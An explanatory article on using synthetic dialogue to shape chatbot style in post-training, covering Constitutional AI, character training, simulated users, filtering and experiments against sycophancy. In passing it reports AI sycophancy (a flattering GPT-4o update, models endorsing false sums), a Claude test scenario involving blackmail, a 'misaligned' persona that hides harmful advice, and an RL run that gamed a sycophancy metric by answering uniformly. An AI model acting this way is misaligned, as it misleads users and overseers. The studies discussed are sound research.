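# Synthetic data for shaping chatbot style, and the risks of training models on their own outputs

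## Post-training, synthetic dialogue and conversational style

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model, a program that predicts text, which its developer has trained further to answer people in conversation. That further training determines what the chatbot will answer and how it sounds, including how long its replies are, how often it hedges, and whether it praises a question before answering it. People wrote the example conversations used to train the first chatbots. Language models now write a large share of them, and a model often trains on examples it wrote itself. This is cheap and gives developers close control over style, but it has raised the worry that a model trained on its own text will become less accurate, become less varied, or develop verbal habits. These are separate problems, and people often cite evidence for one as evidence for another.

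### From text predictor to chatbot

A model first trains on a very large body of text, learning to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). All later training is called post-training. It usually has three stages, and a user's question, "Why didn't my bread rise?", can illustrate what each one changes.

Before post-training, the model continues whatever text it is given. It might follow the bread question with another question from the same forum page or an advertisement for yeast. A developer is more likely to get an answer by formatting the text as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and having the model complete the assistant's part. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes the assistant as a character in a story that the model is writing, and post-training as filling in that character. Anthropic offers this as a theory and is unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour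 it explains.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses. For the bread question, an example might read: "The yeast was probably dead. Stir some into warm water with a little sugar, and if it hasn't foamed in ten minutes, buy a new packet." Training raises the probability of each token in that response, given the question and the tokens before it. After many such examples, the model answers questions and also picks up the style of the examples. If they are two sentences long and skip the greeting, its answers to other questions will tend to look similar.

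Preference training uses comparisons between responses. Suppose the model produces two responses to the bread question, the short one above and another that opens with "Great question!" and lists six possible causes under bold headings. A person or another model marks one as better, and the two form a preference pair. The developer can use many such pairs to train a reward model, which scores responses, or to run direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't need a reward model. DPO directly raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the baseline. If raters mostly mark the response with headings as better, the model will start to use headings in answers on other topics too.

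Nathan Lambert's post-training textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares answers from two models in the open Tülu 3 family, one trained with SFT only and the other with SFT and then DPO. Asked what reinforcement learning from human feedback is, the SFT model gave four paragraphs of plain prose. The DPO model gave much the same information as a short introduction, a numbered list of five items with bold labels, a list of applications, a list of challenges and a closing paragraph. It answered this way even though the developers had used a version of DPO meant to control length.

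In reinforcement learning (RL), the last stage, the model generates several responses to a prompt, a scorer rates each one, and training makes the high-scoring responses more probable. For a mathematics problem, the scorer can be a program that checks the answer. No program can check advice about bread, so a reward model or a language model with a list of criteria scores it instead. Training then reinforces whatever style the scorer rates highly, using text that the model itself produced.

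The stages differ a good deal in size. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of models with public weights and training data. The Instruct version was trained on about 2.2 million SFT examples, 260,000 preference pairs and roughly 105,000 RL prompts. Other language models generated much of the text used in the SFT and preference stages.

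### Why style is hard to pin down

Conversational style includes tone, length, hedging, flattery, stock phrases and formatting. *Character training*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, distinguishes the manner of a response from its content. Lambert gives a clear example in *Lecture 13* of his course on post-training. Researchers trained versions of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to have different personalities and asked each where to buy steroids. Every version declined, but the sarcastic one joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger and the poetic one mentioned rivers carving stone.

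Some flattery, such as "Great question!", adds nothing to a reply, but telling a baker that doubling the salt is an excellent plan is bad advice. That advice is an example of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, a review of research and user complaints, that stock phrases and sycophancy need different evidence. Counting phrases measures wording, while a test for sycophancy has to compare what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted.

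Developers can control some aspects of style with rules, and banning a single phrase is easy. But "I'm so sorry to hear that" is appropriate when a user mentions a death and absurd when they mention a problem with a spreadsheet, and a rule that separates the two has to describe the whole situation. Wu and colleagues note that a list of banned words can also change a model's wording without changing the judgment behind it. Developers also have to decide whose taste the rules should follow. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, written when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, acknowledges that no single default can suit them all.

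Benchmarks (standard tests that give models a score) do not help much either. Lambert writes in *Crafting Model Character and Products* that AI companies make small changes to a model's personality over time, and that these are often hard to see in ordinary benchmarks. Benchmarks can miss larger changes too. *Character training* describes an early-2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, as the biggest subjective change between intermediate versions that Lambert had felt from any major provider. OpenAI published almost nothing about what had changed, and one possible explanation in the essay is that the company could not measure it. Chat benchmarks that do respond to style can reward the wrong thing. So many models gained points by writing longer answers that two popular tests, AlpacaEval and WildBench, added corrections for length.

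The best-known failure was a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on April 25 that year, which flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began withdrawing the update three days later. Neither its offline tests nor its A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users, had caught the behaviour. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting those tests over its informal "vibe checks".

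### What synthetic dialogue is, and why developers use it

In *Lecture 7*, Lambert defines synthetic data as any training data that an AI model generated at least in part, and calls this definition very broad. A synthetic dialogue is a training conversation in which some or all of the turns come from a language model or a template. The term covers four quite different practices.

- **Text from a stronger teacher.** A developer puts the bread question to a more capable model and trains a weaker one on the answer. People in the field loosely call this distillation.
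- **Raw own outputs.** The model answers the question, and the developer trains it, or its successor, on the answer exactly as it came out.
- **Curated own outputs.** The model answers the question twenty times. A person, a rule or a reward model picks the best answer, and only that one goes into the training set.
- **Rewritten own outputs.** The model answers, then revises its answer against a written standard ("no flattery, likeliest cause first"), and the developer trains on the revision. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's early method for Claude, included a step of this kind.

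The obvious attraction of synthetic data is its low cost. Lambert estimates in his lecture that a human preference judgment costs between one and ten dollars or more, while one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. At those prices, labeling as many pairs as Olmo 3 Instruct used would cost between $260,000 and $2.6 million with people and under $2,600 with a model. Models are also much faster, so a developer who dislikes the result can change the instructions and regenerate the whole set. Using models this way became practical only when they reached about GPT-4's ability. Lambert considers earlier ones, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, too unreliable to write or grade training data.

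For style, control and consistency may matter more than price. One model following one set of instructions will produce far more uniform text than a hundred hired writers, who will each interpret "warm but brief" differently. The developer can then search the results and remove a phrase like "Certainly" from every example.

Uniformity also has drawbacks, though. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from early debates about preference data, that human data is noisy but has little bias, while synthetic data has little noise but a lot of bias. Human raters make scattered mistakes that partly cancel out in a large dataset. If a model slightly overrates bulleted lists, it will do so in every judgment, and more data will only reinforce the preference. Developers also lose some of the odd questions and phrasings that people write and a model rarely would. For these reasons, developers still rely partly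 on people. Leading companies guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and Anthropic has described how its researchers closely checked the effect of each trait on Claude 3's behaviour.

### Collapse, diversity loss and verbal tics

Model collapse means degradation over successive rounds of training on model outputs. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers, some of them conflicting, so anyone who uses it should specify what got worse. Suppose a developer retrains a chatbot six times on its own baking advice. At first, it gives dough's rising time as an hour or two. By the sixth round, its answers range from ten minutes to three days, in new wording each time, and most are wrong. Its accuracy has collapsed, but its answers are more varied than before.

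Diversity loss is a fall in the variety of a model's responses. Suppose a hundred parents ask a chatbot for a bedtime story, and each gets a charming one about a fox who learns to share. Each story is better than last year's model could write, so no parent has reason to complain. The loss shows only when someone compares the stories, which have the same plot but no sentences in common.

A verbal tic is a word, phrase or figure of speech that a model uses far more often than the context calls for. Because Wu and colleagues tie the idea to communicative need, they propose measuring both the share of responses that contain the pattern and the share in which a reader also judges it unnecessary or inappropriate. A chatbot that begins every reply with "Let's unpack that" and then gives accurate, varied answers has a tic but no other fault. It could have picked up the phrase in a single round of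 SFT.

The fox stories are invented, but something similar happens in practice. Karouzos and colleagues sampled sixteen responses to each of a set of creative-writing prompts from Olmo 3, both before and after post-training. By a measure of similarity in meaning, the sixteen stories amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones before post-training and about 2.6 after. Yet a language model acting as judge rated the later stories better in more than 97 percent of comparisons. Those ratings may simply reflect the polish that post-training adds, so they are weaker evidence of quality than they look. The fall in variety does not depend on the judge. In the version of Olmo 3 trained to reason before answering, variety of wording rose while variety of meaning fell, so a count of distinct phrases would have wrongly suggested that the stories had become more varied.

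The likely problem depends a good deal on where the training text came from. Collapse is the classic risk when a model trains on its own raw outputs, because nothing from outside corrects its errors. Suppose one in a thousand of a model's answers about bread mentions chlorinated tap water. There is about a 61 percent chance that a sample of 500 answers contains no mention of it. A successor trained only on such a sample will probably mention chlorine even less, and later rounds are unlikely to bring it back. Lambert's lecture calls model collapse "an outdated worry", arguing that it mostly affects unfiltered loops in which a single model trains on itself, and that developers avoid it with human data, several teachers, removal of duplicates and strong filters. That is a reasonable reply to the most catastrophic predictions, but a much weaker answer to concerns about diversity loss or tics,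 since the Olmo 3 models lost variety in a pipeline nothing like an unfiltered loop.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another's output. Across a wide range of cases, a model in such a network collapses if and only if it learns, directly or through other models, from models that have no stable source of information. In one example, a model trains only on another model's synthetic data and does not collapse, because that other model draws only on stable sources. However, a student model can still pick up flattery from a stable teacher without collapsing in this sense.

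When a model is trained on a curated set of its own outputs, the curation adds information that the model lacked. If an experienced baker discards wrong answers about bread, the next model should know more about the subject. The selection also reflects the baker's taste, and the more strictly the baker applies it, the narrower the surviving set is likely to be. Lambert cites research in which language models acting as judges favoured their own writing, which suggests that a model curating its own outputs may reinforce its existing habits. Rewriting has a similar weakness. The written standard can correct a fault, but the reviser chooses the final words of every example, so it seems a tic could easily spread through the dataset.

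The evidence comes in several kinds, and none is enough alone. Mathematical results establish what must happen under stated assumptions, but those assumptions may not match what developers do. Schaeffer and colleagues object that in many prominent collapse results, each round's synthetic data replaces all earlier data, which they consider unrealistic. Laboratory experiments can change one ingredient and hold the rest fixed, so they are the best guide to causes, though they often use small models and few rounds. Measurements of released models cover full-scale products, but a product's data, training methods and filters usually change together, so it is hard to tell which of them caused a difference. User reports show what bothers people in ordinary use, but not how common a fault is, because nobody knows how many conversations went without it. It is also often unclear which model the user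 had. For example, Wu and colleagues describe how the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model on 25 September 2026, three days after launch, and kept the same name for the service.

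## How developers generate and filter synthetic dialogues

Anthropic's way of shaping Claude grew out of a method it described in unusual detail in December 2022. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model that would help with almost anything and tried to make it harmless without having people label harmful replies. The human guidance on harm consisted of 16 short principles and a few worked examples, together called the "constitution". One principle was to choose the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The researchers admit that they picked the principles in a fairly ad hoc way.

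### Constitutional AI, step by step

In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then instruct the model to point out anything harmful in its reply, and it writes that hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When they instruct it to rewrite the reply, it advises against the idea and warns of legal trouble. Finally, the researchers discard the first reply, the critique and both instructions, so the training example contains only the user's question and the revised reply.

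They ran this loop four times on each of 182,831 prompts, drawing a principle at random each time, producing roughly 730,000 rewrites. People had written about 42,000 of the prompts to bait a model into saying something harmful, and a model generated the rest. To keep the new model useful, the researchers added about 270,000 replies to ordinary requests before SFT.

The first rewrite usually removed most of the harmful content. Further rewrites kept raising the harmlessness score, but the helpfulness score fell. Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, and large models rewrote their replies about as well without them. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques anyway because they might partly show how the model arrived at a revision.

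To create preference pairs, the newly trained model then writes two replies to a prompt. Another model receives both, labeled A and B, with one of the principles and a request to choose. If the judging model gives A a probability of 70 percent, the training target is 70 percent. This worked much better than recording only the winner, which treats even a narrow preference as a certainty. The researchers combined 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and used that model for RL.

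Models given too much of this RL put the same comforting language, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", into their replies to most hostile prompts. One model, asked whether white people are superior to other races, correctly said no and then assured the user of their own worth. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and spread the labeling across all 16 principles. The replies seemed to improve, but the evidence is qualitative.

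### From harmlessness to character

Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes how the company adapted this method to give Claude 3 traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Researchers wrote a list of traits in the first person, including "I don't just say what I think [people] want to hear". Claude then wrote user messages relevant to each trait. For the trait quoted here, an example could be a message from a user who is proud of a weak poem. Claude was then shown the traits, wrote several replies to each message, and ranked them by how well they fitted its character. Anthropic trained a reward model on the rankings.

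In 2022, people wrote many of the prompts and made all the helpfulness comparisons. In character training, Claude supplied the prompts, replies and rankings, while people wrote the traits and checked their effects. Those human checks are important because models acting as judges can favour their own writing. The post on character training doesn't include a sample conversation, the dataset size or any measurement of how much a trait changed, so outsiders cannot tell how well the checks worked.

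In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of separate principles with a much longer constitution that explains the reasons behind them. It said that Claude uses this document to make many kinds of synthetic data, and it named four:

- material that helps Claude learn the constitution itself
- conversations in which the constitution might matter
- replies that follow it
- rankings of possible replies

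Anthropic can use all of these to train future versions of Claude. In the announcement, it does not say how much of each it makes or how it filters them. Anthropic also credits several Claude models with first-draft text in the constitution's acknowledgements, so Claude helped write the standard it now uses to revise its own replies.

In May, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gave a much fuller account, including some of the prompts from Anthropic's data pipeline. The data was meant to stop Claude from doing things like blackmailing an engineer in a test scenario, not to change its tone. But most of the steps would work just as well for correcting a fault of style, and an invented example can show how.

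### Choosing the prompts

A developer whose chatbot opens every reply by praising the question might write a one-line standard, "Praise users only for something they have done well, and say what it was." The developer then needs varied user messages to train the chatbot with, but simply asking a model for a thousand of them works poorly. When NVIDIA, a chip company that also releases open models, had a language model invent a population unaided, even the ages did not match the real distribution.

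*NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's toolkit for this kind of work. A dataset in it resembles a spreadsheet. Random sampling fills some columns, such as topic or difficulty, and a language model fills others using the values already in the row. The developer can therefore set the mix in advance instead of relying on a prompt to "be diverse". For the praise problem, the columns might hold fifty topics, five types of user and four kinds of message: a routine question, a bad plan, a good piece of work, and some bad news. That gives 1,000 combinations, and in a quarter of them the user has earned some praise. Without those examples, the model could easily learn never to praise anyone.

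Developers can take the type of user from a ready-made collection such as Nemotron-Personas-USA, which contains a million invented people whose ages, education, jobs and locations follow census statistics. The research institute Ai2 used it to generate about 220,000 examples for each SFT mixture of Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version of Olmo 3. To vary the documents they generated, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude list a hundred types of document and divide them into several thousand subtypes. Claude then wrote several documents of one subtype in a single session, which made it less likely to repeat itself.

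Synthetic dialogues also need varied wording. Greco and colleagues report that changing only the phrasing of a question moved the accuracy of early versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron models by as much as 15 percentage points. Training on varied phrasings roughly halved that sensitivity. Similarly, a chatbot trained not to praise users' questions might still praise messy ones if it was trained only on tidy ones.

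### Simulated users

To shape a habit that appears in every reply, developers need conversations of several turns, so something has to play the user. *DialogueForge* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) took the opening of a real conversation with a chatbot, identified its topic, and had two models continue it, one as the user and the other as the chatbot. Each model saw the full history before writing its next message. To produce training data for a companion chatbot, *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) added a third model, a "director" that decided every five turns whether the pair should stay on the topic or change it.

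In DialogueForge, another model judged whether the user's side of a conversation looked machine-written. With GPT-4o as the user, more than 90 percent of six-message conversations passed in one of the two datasets. Slightly fewer real conversations passed, so the result reflects the judge's limitations as much as GPT-4o's ability. The judge detected simulated users much more often when it saw a real conversation alongside the simulated one. Lengthening conversations from six messages to twelve lowered the pass rate by about 6 percentage points for GPT-4o and about 44 for Llama-3.3-70B. Some models wandered off topic, and others refused to play a human.

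Comparisons with real people are more informative. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks, such as booking a flight, and compared them with 31 simulators doing the same tasks. On a 100-point index of resemblance to the human users, the best simulator scored 76, while separate groups of people scored about 93 when compared with one another. Simulated users were too cooperative and too alike in style, and they gave all their details at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change their approach without comment where a person would have complained. They also rated the service more generously than people did. The human participants were themselves acting out assigned roles, so real customers may differ even more from the simulators.

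These differences matter to developers if they make training less effective. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant by RL, changing only the simulated user, and then tested them with 283 people. An assistant trained with a model told to role-play a user won 51 percent of comparisons with the untrained original, which is indistinguishable from no improvement. An assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real people's messages to ChatGPT won 58 percent.

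Personas helped somewhat. On a benchmark built from real conversations, the win rate over the original was 55 percent with plain role-play, 61 percent with personas and 68 percent with the fine-tuned simulator. A larger model barely improved the role-play results but raised the win rate with the fine-tuned simulator to 75 percent. The gap between fine-tuned and plain role-played users was widest in creative writing and close to zero in mathematics and coding. This is a problem for developers who want to train style with role-played users, though the assistant had only 3 billion parameters and a stronger one might be less sensitive to how its users are simulated.

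The two studies are somewhat hard to reconcile. Suh and colleagues built their best simulator on the recipe of an earlier model called UserLM, yet UserLM-8B scored only 62 on the index that Zhou and colleagues devised, well below ordinary chat models told to play a customer. This may be because booking flights is a different task from open conversation. Resembling people on average and being a good practice partner may also be different qualities. *SimulatorArena* (2025) reaches a more favorable conclusion, that simulators with detailed user profiles can be a cheap and effective substitute for people. However, it studies simulators for testing assistants, and a simulator good enough to rank finished assistants may still be a poor one to train against.

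Developers can fix some of this by hand. Kutasov and colleagues told Claude that its invented users did not sound human because they opened with "Hi there", introduced themselves by name, and explained their situation in long, orderly messages. In the praise example, an overly polite simulated user would probably thank the chatbot for each compliment. The developer would want at least a few simulated users who write "just answer the question".

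### Drafting and rewriting

One of the thousand messages is "can i use baking soda instead of yeast". By default, the chatbot replies, "What a thoughtful question! You're really thinking like a baker. Not as a straight swap, because baking soda needs an acid such as buttermilk, and you'll get soda bread."

Developers can get better draft replies by giving the model an extra instruction, such as "Answer directly, and praise only what deserves it", and deleting it before training. The training example then shows the model behaving that way without being told to. If the instruction stayed in, the model might learn to hold back its praise only when instructed. Kutasov and colleagues used this technique with instructions about honesty and transparency, and the resulting replies made much better training data than replies they had only filtered for good behaviour.

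Developers then rewrite the reply. In the Anthropic pipeline, a fresh instance of Claude does this after reading the conversation and the relevant part of the constitution. For the company's "difficult advice" data, this step mattered more than any other that the researchers tested. Here the revision might be: "Not as a straight swap. Baking soda needs an acid such as buttermilk, and you'll get soda bread." In a longer conversation, the developer should rewrite each reply before the simulated user answers it. Otherwise the user's next message may thank the chatbot for a compliment that the rewrite removed.

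Rewriting can make a good reply worse. Zhang and colleagues had a model grade replies from 1 to 5 and then try to improve them. Replies graded 4 or 5 sometimes dropped to a 3, becoming less coherent or less empathetic, so the team decided to rewrite only those graded 3 or lower. By the same logic, the developer should not rewrite replies that already begin with the answer.

Zhang and colleagues also paid people to edit the finished conversations. The editors replaced robotic phrasing in the synthetic conversations, and they corrected typing errors and removed verbal tics in the conversations between human annotators. This made the data cleaner but may also have removed some of the irregularity that makes human conversation worth collecting.

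### Preference pairs and deserved praise

The draft and the rewrite form a preference pair, with the rewrite marked as better. Zhang and colleagues built their pairs similarly, pairing the polished version of a reply with lower-scoring ones. But if a developer used only these pairs, the better reply would always be the shorter and cooler one, and the model could do well in training just by becoming curt. The data also needs pairs in which the longer or warmer reply is better.

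| The user's message | Marked as better | Marked as worse |
|---|---|---|
| Can I use baking soda instead of yeast? | Not as a straight swap. Baking soda needs an acid such as buttermilk, and you'll get soda bread. | What a thoughtful question! Not as a straight swap. Baking soda needs an acid such as buttermilk, and you'll get soda bread. |
| I'm going to double the salt so the dough rises faster. Good plan? | No, salt slows yeast down. Put the dough somewhere warmer. | I love the initiative! Try it and see how the dough responds. |
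| I baked six loaves and changed only the oven setting. They come out right at 20 degrees above the recipe. Is my oven running cold? | Probably, and changing one thing at a time was the right way to find out. Keep adding the 20 degrees. | Probably. Keep adding the 20 degrees. |

The two replies about baking soda differ only in their opening, so the pair isolates the tic. The salt pair targets sycophancy. In the oven pair, the longer, warmer reply is preferred because it praises the specific, sensible thing the user did. The developer could add another pair for the same message, with that reply preferred over one that begins "Wow, you're a natural scientist!"

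### Scoring and filtering

A model judge now checks each conversation. It needs the user's message as well as the reply, because the reply alone doesn't show whether praise is deserved. Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained a reward model to recognise human-sounding replies. Without the conversation as context, the model relied on surface style, and training against it produced replies that sounded human but made little sense as answers. Greco and colleagues advise using a different model as judge from the one that wrote the text, so that the two are less likely to miss the same problems, and using model judges only for questions that a simple program can't settle.

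Developers often generate far more examples than they keep. In one NVIDIA project on database queries, the filters rejected about 68 percent of 300,000 candidates. Filtering this heavily can change the mix of examples in the dataset. Suppose the judge in the praise example is a little too strict, keeping 90 percent of the 750 conversations without deserved praise but only 30 percent of the 250 with it. That leaves 675 and 75, so the share with deserved praise falls from a quarter to a tenth. Greco and colleagues recommend checking the mix after filtering and correcting it through the sampled columns. To get back to a quarter, the developer would have to start with 750 messages that deserve praise instead of 250, or fix the judge.

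Phrase filters are cruder but useful. To avoid repetition, Kutasov and colleagues told Claude never to use certain names in its documents, including Chen, Sarah and Emily. A filter for "great question" would catch many bad openings in the praise data, but it would miss "I love how you're approaching this". A broader filter for any compliment would also delete the good reply about the oven, so the developer should probably use it only where no praise is due.

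To remove near-duplicates, a program converts each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and drops one of any two conversations whose embeddings are very close. This would catch forty versions of the baking soda question. It would probably not catch that 300 of the rewritten replies now begin with "Short answer:", because those replies cover many subjects and are otherwise different. Counting how often replies begin with the same few words would reveal the repetition in seconds.

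### Mixing with other data

Developers rarely train on such a set alone, because a model trained on one narrow skill can lose others. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues mixed their companion dialogues with general instructions, mathematics and code, and tried many proportions before settling on one. Mixing can reintroduce a fault of style, however. If an earlier version of the same chatbot wrote the general data, thousands of those replies may also open with "Great question!", which could weaken the effect of a thousand corrected conversations. The developer therefore needs to run the phrase search on the whole mixture.

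## Experiments that correct one fault or train one manner

After generating, filtering and mixing such data, a developer still has to test whether it changes the model as intended. In an early experiment at Google DeepMind, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) tried to correct one narrow fault, agreeing with a claim because the user does. Their paper, *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, used dialogues built from a fixed template, so no language model had to write any of the text.

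### An opinion that shouldn't matter

The experiment used Flan-PaLM, a family of Google models that had already gone through SFT on a broad mix of instructions. That SFT had made the fault worse. On questions with no correct answer, about politics, philosophy and language research, the smallest model (8 billion parameters) repeated the user's view 26 percent more often than before. Wei and colleagues also wrote 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Every model except the smallest rejected almost all of them when the prompt included no opinion, but the models tended to agree with a sum when the user claimed to be a mathematics professor and agreed with it.

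To build the training data, the researchers turned labeled examples from 17 public datasets into claims. If a dataset marks the sentence "this movie is great" as positive, that gives a true claim (the sentence is positive) and a false one (it isn't). They then put each claim into a prompt in which an invented user, such as a 69-year-old professor at Stanford, agreed or disagreed with it and asked for the model's view. The correct response depended only on whether the claim was true. The researchers mixed five parts of this data with one part of ordinary instruction data and trained each model for 1,000 steps. Training the smallest model took about 20 minutes on 64 chips.

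Before training each model, the researchers removed examples whose claims it could not judge. They took 100,000 examples, asked the model about each claim without the user's opinion, and dropped those it answered wrongly. Suppose the invented users agree with claims at random. A model that can distinguish true claims from false ones will get every example right by ignoring the user. Otherwise, it has no way to predict when the correct response will side with the user, which happens about half the time, so it will learn to guess. The results fit this explanation. A model with 62 billion parameters resisted the professor's false sums almost perfectly after training on filtered data, but behaved erratically after training on unfiltered data.

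Agreement on the opinion questions fell by 4.7 to 10.0 percent across the four models, even though the training data contained no questions of that kind. On the false sums, the three larger models were almost perfectly accurate whatever the user thought, but the smallest began agreeing with every false sum. Wei and colleagues suspect that it had mostly been guessing. That would have made the filter useless, because a guess about a true-or-false claim is right half the time, so about half of the claims the model couldn't judge would have survived. The training would have seemed successful for this model if judged on the opinion questions alone, where its agreement fell by 8.8 percent.

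### Training without correct answers

The template method needs claims already known to be true or false. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, tried to work without such claims. They drafted 1,000 true-or-false questions with ChatGPT, checked them by hand, and used 800 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. Each question came with a statement of the user's opinion. The researchers asked the model every test question with and without this statement and counted how often the answer changed.

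Mytsyk and colleagues base their reward on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Prelec published in 2004 for getting honest answers from groups of people. For each question, the model writes 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction of how many people would answer "true". An answer scores well if it is more common than predicted. Suppose 48 of the 64 responses answer "false", and all 64 predict that 40 percent of people would answer "true". "False" then earns log(0.75/0.60), or about 0.22, while "true" earns log(0.25/0.40), or about −0.47. A second term rewards accurate predictions. Under certain assumptions about how a model's answers and predictions are related, they prove that a response that just follows the user earns less on average than an honest one, provided the group is large enough.

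With SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, the share of answers that changed fell from 23 to 4 percent, and accuracy when the user's opinion was present rose from 80 to 93 percent. The researchers also trained the same model by SFT, as Wei and colleagues did, on the correct answers to the same 800 questions, and only 1 percent of its answers changed. The methods differ by only three answers on a test of 100 questions, and each result comes from a single training run, which is too little evidence to rank them. But for questions with known answers, the older SFT method looks at least as good, and it took about one eightieth of the computing. The new reward also made little difference to the true-or-false results of three of the four other models the team tried, including Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B.

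In one failed run, the team removed the term that rewards accurate predictions, and SmolLM3 drifted towards giving the same answer to every question. A model that always answers "true" never changes its answer under pressure. With one of the two test prompts, the share of changed answers fell by 24 percentage points, which looks like a large improvement, but accuracy under pressure fell by 25 points.

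### A conversational tone

Training a manner of speaking is easier in one respect, because almost any text can serve as raw material. For *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, Marquardt and Brule (2025) wanted a voice assistant whose answers would sound natural aloud, so they had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write a question and answer from a passage of Wikipedia and then rephrase the answer conversationally. One answer about a swimming pool began "Well, the pool closed down in 1967" and gave the reasons in short, plain clauses.

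A rephrased answer entered the dataset only if it scored at least 75 on the Flesch reading-ease scale, where shorter sentences and words with fewer syllables score higher. If an answer scored below 75, Gemini had up to three more attempts to simplify it. The researchers also rejected any question too similar in meaning to one they already had. They collected 10,000 pairs, kept 1,000 for testing, and trained Llama-3.2-1B on sets of 100 to 9,000. They also trained two of OpenAI's smaller models.

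Marquardt and Brule counted an answer as conversational if it scored 60 or more. Before training, Llama consistently scored below 60, even when instructed to sound conversational. After it was trained on just 100 examples, more than 90 percent of its answers passed in most of the set-ups they tried. Training on more than 1,000 examples added little.

This is good evidence that a small synthetic dataset can change the shape of a model's sentences, but the researchers measured something narrower than "conversational" suggests. They used the same score to select the training examples and to grade the results, which gave the trained models an advantage over the prompted ones. The score would also miss a verbal tic. Marquardt and Brule present the swimming-pool answer, which begins with "Well," as a representative example. If a large share of the others also began that way, the trained model would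 probably do so too, and its grade would not change. To check the content, they compared the meaning of each answer with that of the expected answer, and the match improved with training, which rules out a wholesale loss of sense. However, the expected answers were also in the new style, and a comparison of overall meaning would probably not detect a date changed from 1967 to 1976.

### A whole character

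In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open implementation of the kind of character training that Anthropic had only outlined. Lambert is a co-author, and the sarcastic and poetic replies about steroids in his lecture come from this project. The team gave each of three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, eleven personas. Eight concern manner: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical and poetic. The other three are more about values. The "loving" persona is gentle and validates feelings, "flourishing" tells hard truths and puts humanity's interests first, and "misaligned" hides harmful suggestions in helpful-looking advice.

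The researchers wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each persona. One line for the humorous persona reads, "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". Training then had two stages.

The first stage was DPO. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, acted as the teacher, answering prompts with the constitution and instructions to adopt the character. Some prompts came from an existing dataset. The researchers wrote others to bring out particular statements in the constitution, and had a model expand that list. The untrained student answered the same prompts with no instructions. The teacher's reply always counted as the better of the two. For the sarcastic persona, a question about flat bread might pair a joke about murdered yeast with a plain answer about checking the packet. Because different models wrote the two replies, the student could also pick up habits of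 GLM's unrelated to sarcasm.

In the second stage, each model trained on its own outputs. After DPO, it wrote 1,000 responses to each of ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography. The nonchalant Llama wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Each model also generated 2,000 ten-turn conversations, playing both sides. Maiya and colleagues then ran SFT on all 12,000 texts. They drew partly on work on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another's traits from seemingly unrelated text, and hoped the model would fill in details of the character that the constitution had left out. They found the prose of the conversations far more varied than that of the self-descriptions, and report that this variety improved the quality of the model's writing after training.

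To test how firmly the personas held, they gave the models 500 new prompts with added instructions to drop any role-play and answer naturally. A separate classifier then tried to identify the persona from each reply. Models that had only a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Activation steering, which shifts a model's internal state towards a trait while it generates text, preserved the personas well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Training was the most reliable method on average, and adding the second stage worked better than DPO alone.

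In another test, the original, untrained model wrote the first reply, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the second reply. The table gives the classifier's score for that second reply, where 1 is perfect. It also shows how often a judge found the fully trained model's replies more coherent than those of a prompted or steered model.

| Model | Persona score after DPO only | Persona score after both stages | Judged more coherent than prompting | Judged more coherent than steering |
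|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 | 89% | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 93% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 | 57% | 82% |

The persona scores are stronger evidence than the coherence results. The coherence judge was GLM 4.5 Air, the model that wrote the preferred replies in the first stage, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model-based judges may introduce bias and circularity. Gemma's 57 percent against prompting is also close enough to an even split that it could be chance.

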